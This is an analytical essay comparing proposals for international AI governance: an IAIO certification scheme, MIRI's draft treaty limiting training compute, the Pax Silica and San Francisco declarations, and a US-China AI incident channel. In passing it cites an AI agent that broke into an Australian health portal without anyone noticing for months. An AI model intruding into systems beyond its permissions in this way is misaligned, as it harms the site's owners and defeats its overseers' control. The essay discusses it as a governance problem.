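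If Chile wanted a certificate, its parliament would write the IAIO's minimum standards into law, and a Chilean regulator would license companies and punish those that broke the rules. IAIO assessors would then examine the law and judge whether the regulator could enforce it. They might also rate how well the rules worked in practice, as the FATF does for rules against money laundering.

Trager and colleagues outline three licences that such a law could require. One would be for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the developer would have to describe the project to the regulator in advance. Another would be for companies that train large models, and would depend on their security and past conduct.

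The third licence, which is the closest to an access rule, would be required for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would have to refuse unlicensed developers and projects, account for every chip they bought, and report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes.

These example figures leave a gap. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.8 million chip-hours, so a run of 10²⁴ operations at the same efficiency would take

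2,800,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 930,000 chip-hours.

The smallest training run that needs a licence would take 39 days on 1,000 chips. An operator with 990 chips could therefore host such a run without having to check that the customer has a licence. Lowering the number of chips at which operators must check would close this gap, but the rule would then cover many more small operators.

The scheme borrows most from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground a plane. Enforcement comes from national regulators, for example when the United States bars the airlines of a country whose supervision falls short.

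The import ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on an airline, whose planes are easy to recognise at an airport. Customs officers can't tell whether a factory planned its production with a model from an uncertified country, or whether a programmer used one to write part of an app. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import ban might work for paid AI services, whose sellers are known, but not for a model that people can download. The ban on exporting chips is more practical because chips have few suppliers.

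A country usually loses some trade when it punishes another, so governments prefer to leave punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. If Chile lost its certificate, Germany would have to stop trading with it in AI or risk losing its own. In the earlier enforcement condition, this raises q, the chance that a lax state is penalized, because no government has to make a new decision to punish it.

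The same clause makes the scheme fragile. If the United States left, Germany would have to choose between its certificate and American models, and would almost certainly choose the models. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow, and the scheme would then survive, if at all, only in a weaker form without the compulsory bans.

A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, though governments may accept such clauses mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Aviation accidents also fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, but aircraft improved over those years. And a state with unsafe airlines usually loses its own citizens in the crashes, while most of the harm from a state's lax AI access rules can fall on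 foreigners.

An import ban might also break trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow measures to protect life or essential security, and that a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass the WTO's necessity test. The result depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A ban that failed to keep out downloadable models would be harder to defend, since a measure has to contribute to its aim.

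### Limiting training instead of access

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants states to stop companies from building more capable models. Its researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that could last decades.

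| Operations used in a training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |

DeepSeek's V3 would have exceeded the upper limit by a factor of three. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an existing model, because many strong models are already publicly available and nobody can recall them.

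To enforce these limits, each state would have to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. People with small clusters could therefore do modest training but not build a frontier model in a reasonable time.

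Better algorithms would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, or nine days on the same 16 chips. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Each state would need an agency that knows the relevant researchers and can punish those who break the ban.

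Restricting research is a far heavier demand than a licensing law. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about such restrictions but think a halt would fail without them.

States that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, an order to give up chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. In return for joining, states could own and buy AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders, though the draft still lets outsiders rent monitored ones.

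Scher and colleagues compare each article with older treaties. They justify a limit below the level of existing models by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they already had. The required lists of data centres resemble the missile declarations that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged under the START treaty. The threat to destroy facilities has precedents in the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

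The draft would have done little about the harm that access to AI has caused so far. The espionage group in 2025 and the agent that entered the Australian health portal both used finished models, which the draft lets people keep using. Scher and colleagues recognise this limitation and write that once a model can cause catastrophic harm through use alone, governments will also need controls on use, which would be more invasive.

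### Who would run an international agency?

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, gives an executive council the final say over its technical staff. The council's only members at first are the United States and China. Both must agree to any new decision, including a challenge inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which supplied the model, is stricter, because its council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to monitor the two countries.

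*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits on training but would be governed differently. All member states would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. They would choose ten members of a fifteen-seat council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats. A majority could approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could veto one.

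Small states would have a real say under this version, but the two main AI powers seem less likely to accept it. The agency's staff would monitor chips directly and see developers' training code. Trager and colleagues think inspections of leading companies by an international body would probably spread the companies' secrets. They also consider the nuclear agency's practice of referring violations to the Security Council too political and slow for AI. In their scheme, national regulators deal with the companies and share only what the IAIO needs to judge the country.

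One proposal borrows a rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the leading states more influence without permanently fixing which states those are.

### What the Pax Silica states have signed

The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, has a single clause on enforcement, in which the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue access, influence or control.

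The word "respective" means that each government enforces whatever policies it already has, so a signatory with no access rules would have nothing to enforce and would not be in breach. The members also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or make access depend on enforcement.

Ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today reprints the declaration, which uses "super intelligence" (SI), the term the US government adopted for AI in September.

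Its preamble repeats the enforcement clause almost word for word. The main part defines the sensitive technologies that the signatories want to protect. These include goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a real military or intelligence advantage. The definition also covers technology whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the signatories' security. That could include a hosted model as well as a chip, but the definition doesn't cover harm to countries outside the group.

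A shared definition is a modest start, since governments must agree on what to control before they can coordinate controls. CoCom also began with lists, but its members wrote them into their own laws, which the San Francisco signatories have not promised to do. The signatories propose five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption in key sectors and supply chain security, but none has the job of checking whether members enforce their rules.

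States seem to have gained little from signing the declaration so far. The American rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore took effect four days after Singapore signed. The United Arab Emirates had already gained licence-free access in July, before the declaration. Neither case would help a government choose between hiring inspectors and signing declarations.

### The US–China incident channel

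The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in late September 2026, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that one refers to super intelligence and the other to artificial intelligence. The governments scheduled the next exchange for November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they had not settled which kinds of incident to communicate about or what information to share.

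The planned US-China AI incident channel would not require either state to control its companies, but it won't work well unless both do. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into a foreign website would be a likely trigger.

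Reporting rules matter because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI was slow both to notice the Australian break-in and to report it. The American reporting requirement of 9 October is a first step.

A formal notice could also strengthen a claim under the due diligence duty, because the government that received it could no longer say it didn't know. Only these two governments have the channel, so it would not help Australia.

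Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The channel does match an early step in the MIRI plan, which builds up to its treaty in stages. That stage also includes yearly confidential disclosures about powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs, but the two governments have announced neither.

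| | Certification | MIRI draft | San Francisco Declaration | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law each state must pass | Licences for large models, developers and data centres | Bans on large training runs and some research | None | None |
| Who checks the state | International assessors | Mainly American and Chinese inspectors | Nobody | Nobody |
| Cost of failing | Lost trade in AI and chips | Sanctions, and strikes as a last resort | None stated | None stated |
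| Reward for joining | Chips and export markets | Chips under supervision | Five working groups | Warning of incidents |
| Treatment of outsiders | No chips, and no AI sales to members | No chip sales, and strikes if they build superintelligence | Not mentioned | Not covered |

### One lax country under two designs

Suppose a small country has a licensing law, but its regulator has never refused anyone a licence. A data centre there rents 800 of its 2,000 H100 chips to a front company for a criminal gang. The gang spends three days retraining an open-weight model to break into computers, then uses it to attack hospitals in other countries. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the retraining uses about 2 × 10²³ operations.

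Under the certification scheme, the data centre is large enough to need a licence and should report the customer, but it doesn't, and the regulator doesn't ask. The licence for large models may not apply, because the run uses fewer than 10²⁴ operations unless the rules also count those used to train the original model. Nobody outside the country checks individual companies unless the country's government has asked the IAIO to, so the attack goes ahead.

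The scheme starts to work afterwards. Foreign governments complain, assessors visit, and the country could lose its certificate. If the IAIO moved at the pace of the FATF's grey-listing, this process would take a year or more. The country would then lose access to new chips and foreign customers for its AI products, which gives it a strong reason to hire inspectors, but it would keep the 2,000 chips it already has.

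The MIRI draft would trigger action against the same gang much sooner. It would ban retraining with more than 10²³ operations, and 800 H100s would pass even the 10²² limit in about three and a half hours. Inspectors monitoring the facility should notice by then. If the government had hidden the data centre, another member could demand an explanation, due within five days, and then request an inspection, which would take place within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires both the United States and China to agree, and the case would stall if the country were a close ally of either.

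The draft also fails if the gang runs the open model without retraining it. The limits on training would allow this even if the gang used the model to attack hospitals.

The draft could also go too far, because it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The gang's three-day run could therefore be used to justify a military strike on the data centre, though the draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate. A government might hesitate to sign a treaty under which a customer's crime could lead to a military strike.

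### Objections from Washington, Beijing and poorer states

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This counts heavily against the MIRI draft, which would give inspectors, half of them Chinese, a veto over medium-sized American training runs, but less against certification, under which American officials would write and enforce American law. The United States already judges foreign governments' enforcement when it decides on chip licences, and has long done the same for airlines.

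The United States would have to let foreigners judge its enforcement. It already lets the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) do this, but it later repealed much of the company ownership reporting that an FATF evaluation had helped bring about. The United States would probably keep its certificate whatever the assessors found, because few members could do without American AI.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Pax Silica looks much like such a group. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a club of like-minded states would be quicker to set up and better at sharing sensitive information, but would have less legitimacy with states outside it.

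A certificate open to any country that met the standard would address part of this complaint, but Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China could pass every test and still face American export controls, so it would take on the duties without the main reward. The MIRI draft would give China equal status with the United States but leave almost every other government out of the final decisions.

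Poorer states object that they would pay for rules written to protect others. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which shows how widely governments share this concern. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of such states. Each government would avoid the cost of a technical agency and keep the power to punish companies.

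They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the nuclear agency, who compared its work to a lift company's inspections, which are more credible than the building owner's own. The service is a good answer to the shortage of inspectors that slowed Resolution 1540. But a country has little reason to join if all it gains is permission to buy chips it can't afford. A share of computing power for certified countries would be a more valuable reward, but someone would have to pay for it.

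### Can outsiders verify that a state enforces its rules?

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services can find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. A hundred H100s in their servers draw about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifty electric ovens. Chips that report securely on their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues think a version robust against a determined state is two to five years away.

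Counting chips would not show whether a government makes companies check their customers. Laws and official statistics are also weak evidence, since a country with no recorded breaches, such as Malaysia, may not be looking for them.

Assessors could instead pose as suspicious customers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested company registration this way in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries asking to set up companies anonymously. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A review of written laws could easily have ranked the rich countries above the tax havens.

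The same test would also work for cloud companies and hosted models. If a country's providers rejected all 60 randomly assigned test customers who should fail the checks, an assessor could be about 95% confident that they would accept fewer than one in twenty such customers. Host governments would have to permit the tests, and a foreign intelligence service would disguise itself better than any assessor could. But the result would measure what companies do, so a government could not improve it by passing a law without enforcing it.

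For open weights, an assessor could check only whether the home state had examined the model before its release. Accidents inside a company are harder still to check, because the evidence is in the developer's own records. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum to help bring out such evidence. Certification could require companies to report incidents and let assessors compare the reports with what foreign victims found. In the Australian case, that comparison would have revealed nothing for months, because neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed the break-in.
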